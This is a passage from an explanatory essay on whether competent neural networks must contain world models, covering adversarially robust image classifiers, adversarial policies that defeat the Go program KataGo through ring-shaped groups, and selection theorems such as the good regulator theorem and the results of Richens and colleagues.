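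The lower bound allows large networks to have low sensitivity, but training has to produce it. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and was still easy to fool. When training does control the Lipschitz constant, size seems to help. Hu and colleagues made their network four times wider on a 400-class part of ImageNet, which raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% and accuracy without any attack from 40.5% to 51.7%. On CIFAR10, a larger network at first had lower certified accuracy at the largest radius (43.3% instead of 45.9%), which they attribute to the small training set. After they added synthetic images, enlarging the network further improved the results at every radius.

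Low sensitivity does not require a structured model, though. To show that their bound is close to the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump around each training image, whose height is the image's label. The function needs n(d + 1) parameters, about 47 million for MNIST-sized data, and its Lipschitz constant is low if the images are far enough apart. But it only memorizes the training images, and its output is zero for any image that is not close to one of them. Capacity alone can therefore make a memorizing network smooth, which counts against the idea that adversaries force networks to learn structure.

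A small, structured model may also achieve a low Lipschitz constant if it learns the true relationship without fitting the noise, because the law of robustness applies only to networks that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could also avoid the need for a large network.

### Whether robust classifiers have better models of objects

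A classifier of still photographs does not need to represent how the world changes, so the definition of a world model used so far does not quite apply. A weaker expectation is that a robust classifier should tell objects apart by their defining properties.

The gradient of a classifier's output shows which small pixel changes would affect the output most. For an ordinary network, the gradient usually looks like noise, whereas Tsipras and colleagues found that the representations of robust networks agree better with human perception and with the main features of the image. Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a simple model of two classes, each a cloud of points, in which adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line joining the clouds' centres. They interpret the training as a way for people to impose a preference on the features a network uses. If so, gradients look more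 natural partly because people chose which changes count as small, rather than because of a discovery about objects.

Reznik and colleagues also cite evidence from biological vision. In several studies, researchers designed images to control the activity or output of robust networks, and the same images had corresponding effects on what people saw and on responses in the visual cortex of monkeys. In one recent study, images designed for robust networks had stronger effects than those designed for ordinary networks. Robust networks evidently share some sensitivities with people and monkeys, but they may not draw the boundaries between categories in the same places.

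To test the boundaries directly, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator and an automatic search to make 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. One might favour "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgments for each image. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

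This result is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it sounds, because when two classifiers disagree and a person has to side with one of them, their average agreement with people must be 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people nearly every time while the others agreed less often, but none did. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were unusually difficult, and the experiment did not include ordinary classifiers. In earlier work on simpler images, Golan and colleagues found that people tended to side with robust classifiers against ordinary ones.

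Adversarial training probably brings classifiers closer to human categories but still leaves them far from matching those categories. Among the 17 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues say the gap remains because adversarial training controls predictions only within a small distance of real photographs and does not directly affect category boundaries farther away. They suggest training classifiers to model what images of each class look like, instead of only telling the classes apart. On MNIST and CIFAR10, classifiers that did this predicted human judgments better, but nobody has yet tested whether the advantage holds for category boundaries on ImageNet.

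## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

Training against an adversary does not necessarily remove the kind of weakness that adversarial images exploit. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, had this kind of weakness even though it learned the board game by playing against itself. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, which faces no adversary during training, KataGo faced one in every training game, and that opponent improved as fast as KataGo did.

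### Liberties, network and search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it.

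KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead by following promising moves and replies, evaluating the resulting positions with the network, and searching more along moves that lead to good positions. Each *visit* adds one position to the search. KataGo plays games against itself, and the network is trained on them to predict the search's choice of move and the winner.

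*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) estimates that KataGo's network, without search, plays like a weak professional. With more than 128 search visits per move, KataGo is better than any human. With 512, its estimated rating is over 600 points above the top human player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so it can work out the board after any sequence of moves. In that sense KataGo has a perfect world model, which its programmers supplied. But it can't search to the end of most games, so it has to learn which positions are good.

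### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It had its own network and search. Whenever the search reached KataGo's turn, it took the move from KataGo's network. The adversary trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger networks, and then against KataGo with more search.

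The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second adversary also beat KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
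|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points either way, but the fall from 97% is clear. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It may have lost some games because its search modeled human opponents as playing like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

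People can use the strategy too. Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program available on the server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. A person can understand and explain this weakness, unlike the tiny changes that fool image classifiers, and it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

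### Groups that form a ring

The adversary begins by placing a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones eventually join in a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring while KataGo builds a large lead elsewhere. In one game that the paper analyses in detail, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin at any time before move 189. A person who had played for a few months might have found the right move. In such games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, and often until one move before.

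KataGo's network wrongly estimates whether the ring is in danger, a judgment that beginners make routinely. The program still always applies the capture rule correctly.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that its network counts the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. The network is *convolutional*, which means that each layer computes its values for a point on the board mainly from nearby points, so information about liberties has to spread from stone to stone. In a group that branches like a tree, this information can spread without any liberty being counted twice. In a ring, it can travel all the way round and be counted again, so the network judges a ring with few liberties to be very safe.

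A commenter on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, apparently Wu again, estimates that a simple rule of this kind would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and is more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens. If so, KataGo relies on a heuristic that is nearly always right, and self-play puts little pressure on it to learn anything better.

KataGo's network doesn't have to count the liberties a group has now, because a hand-written algorithm gives it those counts as input. If double counting occurs, it more likely affects a harder estimate, such as how many liberties the group could gain.

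Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference completed or broke a ring but didn't affect which groups were alive, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A layer of the 2022 network contains 256 *channels*, each holding one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. Changing a stone in a ring that was already broken had no such effect.

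These channels evidently carry information about rings, but they may reflect the error without causing it. Editing them and checking whether KataGo then evaluates rings correctly would help settle this, but no one seems to have published such an experiment.

A language model tested in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) also seems to rely on local cues. A move gives *atari* if it leaves a group with exactly one liberty. The test used pairs of positions in which the same move gave atari in one but not in the other. The model answered "atari" for both positions in 58.1% of pairs and got both right in only 14.6%. Language models are very different from Go programs, so this is at most a loose parallel.

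### How far search makes up for the error

When a capture is only a few moves away, the search can reach positions in which the stones have already been captured, so it no longer depends on the network's evaluation of the ring. To test how much more search helps, an expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

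But an adversary trained against more search sets traps that must be spotted further ahead. The last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games that an earlier adversary won against 1,600 visits, and an average of 8.4 moves before it in games that the fully trained adversary won against ten million visits. If a search considered just five options at each turn, two more moves would multiply the number of sequences by 25. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

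The search also depends on the network to select which moves to explore. If the network gives a saving move a low probability, the search visits it rarely and may take a very long time to find that it matters.

Search is therefore a partial substitute for a correct evaluation. Like high gain, it reduces errors without correcting their source, and each further reduction is harder to achieve. Unlimited search would remove the errors, as unlimited gain would in the simplest control loop, but neither is possible in practice.

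### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo with a moderate amount of search won all 400 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

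Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. The other was a new program built on a *vision transformer*, in which attention can link any two parts of the board directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence. The last column of the table compares the computation used to train the attack, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the program.

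| Defence | New attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Attack's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
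| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

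In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. Against the May network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for the equivalent of another 293 days on one graphics processor, less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo's network. The adversary learned an attack with a larger, oblong ring, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

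During the nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In each round it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits. But after the ninth round, it lost 42% of its games to the final adversary even at 65,536 visits. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to KataGo's original network with equal search. Tseng and colleagues say that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, so the drop in strength probably came from the training method.

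The transformer was a test of whether convolution caused the weakness. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won the 78% of games shown in the table. The attack used 467% as much computation as the program's training, mainly because the program had trained for a short time. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness. But the transformer also learned from self-play, so networks may still misjudge rings because they rarely see them in training.

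The May 2024 network seems to be the newest version of KataGo targeted in any published attack. Larger KataGo networks were already appearing that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them, so it is unclear whether the KataGo of 2026 would lose to a newly trained adversary.

### Whether more training would be enough

One reply is that these defences used too little training or variety. Rings can vary in size, number of liberties and the state of the group inside, and they appeared in well under 1% of KataGo's training games. The nine-round program trained on more of them, but every adversary it faced descended from the original one and used a ring. More rounds would have taken a lot of computation, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go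 program.

There are some signs of progress. The ring attack on the December 2023 network almost always built the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that training had stopped other shapes from working. Against the nine-round program, the separate adversary did well at 512 visits but stopped improving at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had quickly learned to beat KataGo.

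People need far fewer examples. The ring attacks look much alike to a human player, and an amateur can defend against any of them almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring. For the defended programs, new variants were at least partly new problems. At 16 visits, the nine-round programs still lost a significant share of games to the adversaries they had trained against. Their networks had only partly learned to evaluate even the familiar rings, and search compensated for much of what they had not learned.

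The defences therefore protected the networks against known attacks without producing a reliable general concept of when a group is alive. This conclusion is based on win rates, and no one seems to have examined the defended networks closely enough to find out what they learned instead. The taxi network trained on random walks had an accurate map but sometimes failed to track its position, and a defended Go network might likewise contain a better concept than its results suggest.

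KataGo's record is evidence against a simple version of the necessity claim, in which pressure from an adversary is enough to make a network replace its shortcuts with a general rule. Self-play probably put little pressure on the network, because both players had the same blind spot and neither could exploit it. When KataGo trained against the adversary, the mistake lost games, but only in the kinds of position that the adversary produced.

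## Theorems on when competence requires a model

Studies of Go programs and taxi networks can show what those networks learned, but not what every competent system must contain, because another network might do the same job differently. A *selection theorem* proves that any system that reaches a given level of performance must have a certain internal structure. Planning theory mostly proves that an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach goals) can act optimally if it has a model of its environment, but not that it needs one.

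The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They proved much less than the title claims. Thobani points out that, under their definition, a regulator is a model if its state is any function of the system's state, even a constant one. His example is a golf green that slopes so that every putt ends in the hole. A putter that always points at 63 degrees is then a good regulator, and by this definition it models the position of the hole. The proof also shows only that some good regulator is a model in this sense, not that all of them are.

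Newer theorems deal with the constant regulator by requiring success at many tasks that call for different actions.

### Adapting to known changes

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem of this kind in 2024. According to the summary in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), an agent with low *regret* across a rich enough family of *interventions* must have learned an approximate causal model. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable, and interventions are outside changes to the process that generates its environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention.

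This is the selection theorem most relevant to distribution shift. But its agent receives a label for each intervention and only has to respond correctly, whereas a network in use usually has to detect the shift itself. The agent also needs low regret under every intervention in the family, which is a very high standard. Like any selection theorem, this one doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

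### Goals that work as questions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another never changes. The agent always observes the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Here a world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities, accurate to within a stated error, that someone can work out from the agent's choices alone. The test is therefore behavioural and doesn't require examining activations.

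A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or several such sequences joined by "or". Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

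Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to find this number without touching the door. The experimenter gives the robot a goal with two options:

- switch on a red lamp, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times, or
- switch on a green lamp, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its choice of lamp is a bet. With k = 6, red succeeds 35% of the time and green 65%, so the best robot chooses green. With k = 7, red succeeds 62% of the time, so it chooses red. The experimenter raises k from zero, sees the robot switch to red at 7, and estimates the probability of the door opening as 7/10.

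The method also works on a much worse robot, one with δ = 0.5. This robot may choose either lamp when k is 6 or 7, because the worse option is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. But at k = 5 and k = 8 the worse option succeeds only 15% of the time, so the robot has to choose the better one. It therefore first chooses red when k is 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

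A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, with one subgoal for the lamp and two for each push. The proof uses the same kind of either-or goal for every transition, so the guarantee has to hold only for these goals, not for every goal the agent could receive.

### The error bound

Let N be the number of attempts and k* the value at which the agent first chooses "at most k". The guarantee implies that the number of successes has a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of being k* or more, and the same probability of being k* or less. The number of successes has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)). A standard inequality for the tails of a distribution then puts k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP. Dividing by N and using N = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate:

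|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, where the bound is largest, it has these values:

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Goal depth affects the error bound more than the failure rate does. At depth 101, reducing δ from 0.5 to 0 lowers the bound only from 0.10 to 0.07, while keeping δ at 0.5 and increasing the depth to 1,001 lowers it to 0.03. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals make the estimate arbitrarily accurate. When δ is very small, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

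The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 allows an error of 0.005, about five times the probability. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound, so it could have the kind of rare weakness that an adversary looks for.

When an outcome is certain or impossible, the bound is zero. An agent that bets on an impossible outcome always fails, so any δ below 1 rules out such bets. In the taxi studies, a given street always leads to the same place, so an agent that met the guarantee there would reveal the whole map exactly. But those networks accept only a destination as their goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

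Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the guarantee. With goal depths up to 50, the average error was still only 0.034 for the agents with the most experience, compared with 0.157 for those with the least. These agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it is not evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

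### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is infinite at depth 1, where the agent must reach its goal with its very next action. This could be a weakness of the proof, but Richens and colleagues also show that these agents do not need a world model. An optimal agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If pushing the door works at least as well as knocking, the agent pushes, whether pushing works 5% or 95% of the time, so no procedure can recover the probability from its choices.

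Like such an agent, the high-gain controller reacts only to the present error. It may keep a room within a degree of its target for years, but depth is the number of subgoals, not the length of time, and the theorem's goals don't include keeping a condition true indefinitely. The controller also has a single goal, so its choices reveal very little about its environment. The theorem is therefore consistent with the control loop that stayed within tolerance by gain alone. A model is necessary in the theorem because the goals are varied and deep, whereas a system can be accurate at one unchanging task without one.

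### Average performance

Real agents seldom meet a guarantee that covers every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that regret is low on average, and it allows agents to choose between actions at random. The method again relies on bets. Suppose the better of two bets wins with probability 0.75 and the worse with probability 0.25. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w has a regret of 2w/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.1 picks the worse bet 15% of the time. When the two bets are almost equally likely to win, picking the worse one adds almost no regret, so low regret is little evidence of what the agent has learned.

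Nayebi's bound on the average error has two main terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of attempts grows. The other is at least as large as the average regret and doesn't shrink, because an agent with an average regret of 0.1 may be completely wrong about a tenth of its goals, however deep they are. Depth therefore matters much more than the failure rate only when the guarantee covers every goal. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the error also stopped falling. The average for the agents with the most experience fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and then stayed there, as one would expect if the agents' own models contained errors.

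An average guarantee suits trained networks better, but it can hide serious local failures. KataGo played superbly against ordinary opponents but lost nearly every game to an adversary that built rings of stones.

### What an agent has to remember

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when an agent observes only part of the state. Such an agent has to rely on memory, because two situations that look the same may require different actions.

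Nayebi tests such an agent by fixing a series of actions and having it bet on whether some event will follow. Two histories can end in the same observation but require opposite bets, with the right bet winning with probability at least 0.75 in each case. If the agent's memory is identical after both histories, it must bet wrongly after at least one of them. When this happens for 30% of the combinations of histories and tests, the average regret is at least 0.1, so an agent with lower regret must distinguish more of these histories in its memory. The tests have to include some likely and some unlikely events, or an agent could do well by always giving the same answer, like the fixed golf putter.

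Simple bets of this kind show only whether an event is more likely than not. Nayebi recovers the event's probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As with the lamps, the point at which the agent switches gives the probability. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root mean square error of the estimated probability is at most 0.15.

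Yamin and colleagues study agents that must detect a hidden change for themselves. They prove that if two hidden conditions require different actions in the same place, a nearly optimal agent's memory there must differ between the conditions. "Nearly optimal" means that the agent's loss is small compared with what it would lose by choosing the wrong action there, after allowing for how often and how late it reaches that place.

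In the test environment, a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent must reach the end of a specified arm, but in one of the two conditions the up and down controls are swapped. Picking an arm at random would succeed half the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. Networks with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When they first reached the fork, a linear probe could not identify the condition from their activations, since nothing had yet revealed it. After they had tried one arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time.

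Among the networks with memory, the one with the highest success rate received its last three observations and its previous actions instead of keeping a summary of its experience. Those inputs are enough to infer which way a control moved it. A decoder predicting the next position at the fork from this network's activations was wrong 33% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common position. For a network with a learned memory that received only its positions, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for guessing, but this network succeeded less often. With only eight training runs per design, the ranking by success is uncertain, but a more decodable model evidently did not guarantee better performance.

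Yamin and colleagues also prove that a decoder for the local transitions exists if the memory can predict how well each action would do at a rich set of one-step goals. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because the values of these goals are predictions about the next state. The theorem on separating hidden conditions assumes less and is more informative about what competence requires.

### A lookup table that contains a world model

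An agent can satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem with a lookup table. Their test environment has about 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts per goal, 50 values of k matter for each transition, so a table of about 100,000 one-bit answers covers all the bets. The agent also needs a 400-entry table that gives an action leading towards the target for each pair of current and target states. If all the entries are right, this agent makes every bet perfectly and can carry out the rest of the goal.

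The table stores no probabilities and never works out the consequences of an action. But the experimenter can recover the transition probabilities from its answers just as well as from those of an agent that plans, so by the theorem's definition the table contains a world model. Richens and colleagues call learning the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) "informationally equivalent" to learning the model, but they do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem shows that the information is present, but it does not show that the agent stores it in a compact or structured form.

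A compact agent could store just the value of k at which each bet changes. This takes 6 bits per transition instead of 50, or 12,000 bits in all. With 500 attempts per goal, the full table would take a million bits and the compact version only 18,000. If the environment changes, for example because the door gets stickier, the compact agent has to correct one number, while the agent with the full table may have to correct dozens of answers.

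Requiring an agent to pursue every goal of a given depth, rather than the few used in the proof, would rule out a complete table of answers but not a set of rules that each cover many cases, as with long sums. In an environment with 20 states, there are 2 × 10²⁷ goals that list 21 states to visit in order, far too many for any network to store an answer for each. But the 400-entry table handles all of these goals, because the agent only has to head for the next state on the list.

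The theorem applies to such rules too. If a bag of heuristics met the guarantee, an experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, much as the local rules in Othello-GPT together produce the board. The theorem therefore limits the sufficiency claim, without refuting it, by showing that heuristics good enough for many deep goals must together contain accurate information about how the environment changes.

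The same short procedure works for every agent that meets the guarantee. It halves the range of k with each question, so it needs only about six questions per transition at 50 attempts. Because the information is this easy to extract, there is a good reply to the suspicion that anything would count as a model under such a loose definition. With a trained probe, by contrast, it can be unclear whether the network or the probe computed the information.

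### Models that nothing uses

Thobani makes a triviality objection to the internal model principle by looking for systems that fit its definition of a model but obviously don't contain one. Under this definition, the controller's next state must depend only on its current state while regulation is perfect, and different states of the outside source must correspond to different states of the controller.

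His counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring on bumpy ground. He treats the spring as the controller and counts regulation as perfect whenever the bicycle is level. Since the height of the ground determines the force on the spring, each height corresponds to a different spring length, as the second part requires. But the spring only gets shorter when pressed and has no model of the ground.

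The post *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* retells another of Thobani's examples. High and low waves alternate, hitting a beach once an hour. If the first wave is high, it throws a radioactive rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. Later waves never move the rock. The rock's radioactivity indicates how many hours have passed. Together with the rock's position, this determines whether the current wave is high or low, so by the principle's definition the rock models the waves. The example depends on describing the rock in an unusual way, by whether an even or odd number of hours has passed, but the definition allows this.

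Thobani concludes that a model must make predictions that represent something in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its behaviour. The newer theorems exclude the rock and the spring at the first step, because neither can pursue a variety of goals. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also yields real predictions, in this case transition probabilities. But an experimenter extracts them, and the lookup-table agent cannot apply them to a goal outside its table, so the theorem meets only the first half of Thobani's requirement.

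*Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, from the Dovetail research fellowship, accepts the principle's proof but argues that the principle is a poor selection theorem for agents. The principle allows no randomness, does not require the controller to affect its environment, and covers only the period when everything is already going well, whereas an agent also has to get from bad states to good ones. A reader of a companion post, *The Internal Model Principle*, complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, but replied that the interesting claim is that real controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions.

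The setting of Richens and colleagues avoids most of these faults because transitions are random and the agent has to act to reach its goals. But the Dovetail post also requires a causal link, so that a change in the world leads to a change in the model. A theorem about a fixed environment can't establish that link. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. If two variables change together, the transition probabilities are usually the same whichever one affects the other, so an agent can pursue every goal optimally without information about the direction of causation. An agent needs that information if it has to adapt to outside changes in one of the variables. They conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

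### Limited memory

In 2021 John Wentworth proposed a repair of the good regulator theorem that uses limited memory to obtain a compact model. In his version, the regulator receives data before it learns which goal to pursue, and in the meantime it can keep only a summary of the data. Wentworth later set up a research programme to find more results of this type, according to *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a response to his work.

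Suppose a robot watches 100 pushes on the sticky door and will later have to bet on how often the door opens in a new series. It could store the whole record in 100 bits. But if the pushes are independent, their order is irrelevant, and the number of times the door opened contains everything useful. This number has 101 possible values and fits into 7 bits. To be ready for any bet, the robot has to keep the count, and if it has only 7 bits of memory, it also has to discard the order. If only one bet could ever come up, a single bit would be enough, so what the robot must remember depends on the variety of its goals.

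Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If two agents both have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither agent's memory makes distinctions that the tests don't require, then their memories are the same apart from the labels. This result also assumes compactness, and the proof doesn't rule out an agent with spare capacity that also stores the raw record.

*Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* also objects that controllers in Wentworth's setting model the environment only in the sense that they respond to it, without modelling how it changes. The count of openings, for example, summarises evidence about the door but contains no rule for how one state leads to another.

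The assumption of scarce memory is also doubtful for trained networks. The network that learned modular addition had room for the complete table, and it more likely lost its memorized answers because of weight decay than because of a lack of space. Wentworth's argument could still apply if training penalizes stored detail as a shortage of space would. The strength of that penalty depends on the training method, and a designer can change it without changing the number of parameters.

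## How capacity differs from gain

The table compares the trained networks by what they could do, what made them fail and whether anyone has found a structured model inside them. Othello and the taxi routes have two rows each because the training data affected the results so much.

| Network | Tolerance met | Stress applied | What failed | Structured model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, addition | 97% of sums right with numbers up to 300 (Llama3-8B) | Fifteen-digit numbers with long carries | Over 80% of answers, in an informal test of a Llama model | Undetermined: many small rules that share a circular code |
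| Othello, synthetic games | One illegal move in 10,000 | Half of the moves replaced by an adversary | 3% of games | Present, produced by many rules |
| Othello, championship games | Practically every game legal | One move in ten replaced at random | 95% of games | Undetermined |
| Orbits | Error 80 times smaller than repeating the last position | Fine-tuning to predict forces | The force law | Undetermined: no sign of Newton's law, but a related network encodes the ellipse |
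| Taxi, shortest paths | 99% of routes valid | One move in ten replaced at random | 92% of routes | Little sign of an accurate map |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% of routes valid | Three moves in four replaced by an adversary | 37% to 49% of routes | Present, but the network loses its position |
| Addition modulo 113 | All training pairs right | New pairs | Most answers at first, almost none later | Absent at first, then present |
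| Image classifiers | About 95% of ordinary CIFAR10 photographs | Changes too small to see | Almost any answer | Undetermined |
| Go (KataGo) | Better than any human | An adversary trained to beat it | 97% of games at 4,096 visits | Rules supplied by programmers, but no reliable judgement of rings |

The verdicts in the last column come from different tests, so the evidence for "present" is stronger in some rows than in others. It is strongest for modular addition and the random-walk taxi network, where researchers edited or removed the structure and the output changed as expected.

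In a simple control loop, the gain alone determines the error that a constant disturbance leaves, whereas capacity is a much poorer guide to how well a network will perform. Size doesn't explain which networks held up in Othello or on the taxi routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared five taxi networks and conclude that the training data matter most. The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount, since Liu and colleagues point out that gravitational forces did not emerge in the orbit network even with 20 billion training tokens.

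### No error signal during use

A high-gain controller keeps measuring its error while it runs, but a network that answers a single question gets no feedback on whether its answer was right, so it runs in what engineers call *open loop*. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to AI agents that choose a whole sequence of actions from their first observation. In *closed loop*, an agent adjusts each step to what it has just observed.

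Suppose that in the earlier loop, dx/dt = −x + u + d, a controller without a sensor stores the action u = −1, which exactly cancels the usual disturbance of 1. If the disturbance rises to 1.2, an error of 0.2 remains for as long as the rise lasts. Feedback with a gain of 15 and no stored action leaves an error of 0.075, and using both leaves 0.0125. Stored knowledge and feedback work well together because feedback only has to correct the error left by the stored action.

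A language model writing a long answer receives its own earlier words as input, but this is not feedback in the control engineering sense, because nothing outside the model indicates whether those words were right. The orbit networks that continued from their own predictions drifted off course for the same reason.

*SC$^{2}$-WM* (2026) describes a navigation agent that uses its world model to predict the result of a provisional action, compares the predicted state with the current one, and revises its internal state before it decides. The paper calls this process "closed-loop" but explains that it is an internal refinement loop, whereas classical feedback relies on measurements of the environment. The check may catch a bad plan, but it provides no independent way to detect errors in the world model.

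### What gain covers and what rules cover

A loop's *bandwidth* is the range of frequencies over which its feedback is effective. With a gain of 15, the simple loop reduces every disturbance slower than one cycle every six seconds to less than a tenth of its uncorrected effect. This holds for a daily wave, a slow drift, an open door or a disturbance of a shape nobody has seen before, provided that the sensor registers its effect and the actuator is strong enough.

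A stored rule helps only with inputs in its own region. That region may be very large, but the training data determines its boundaries.

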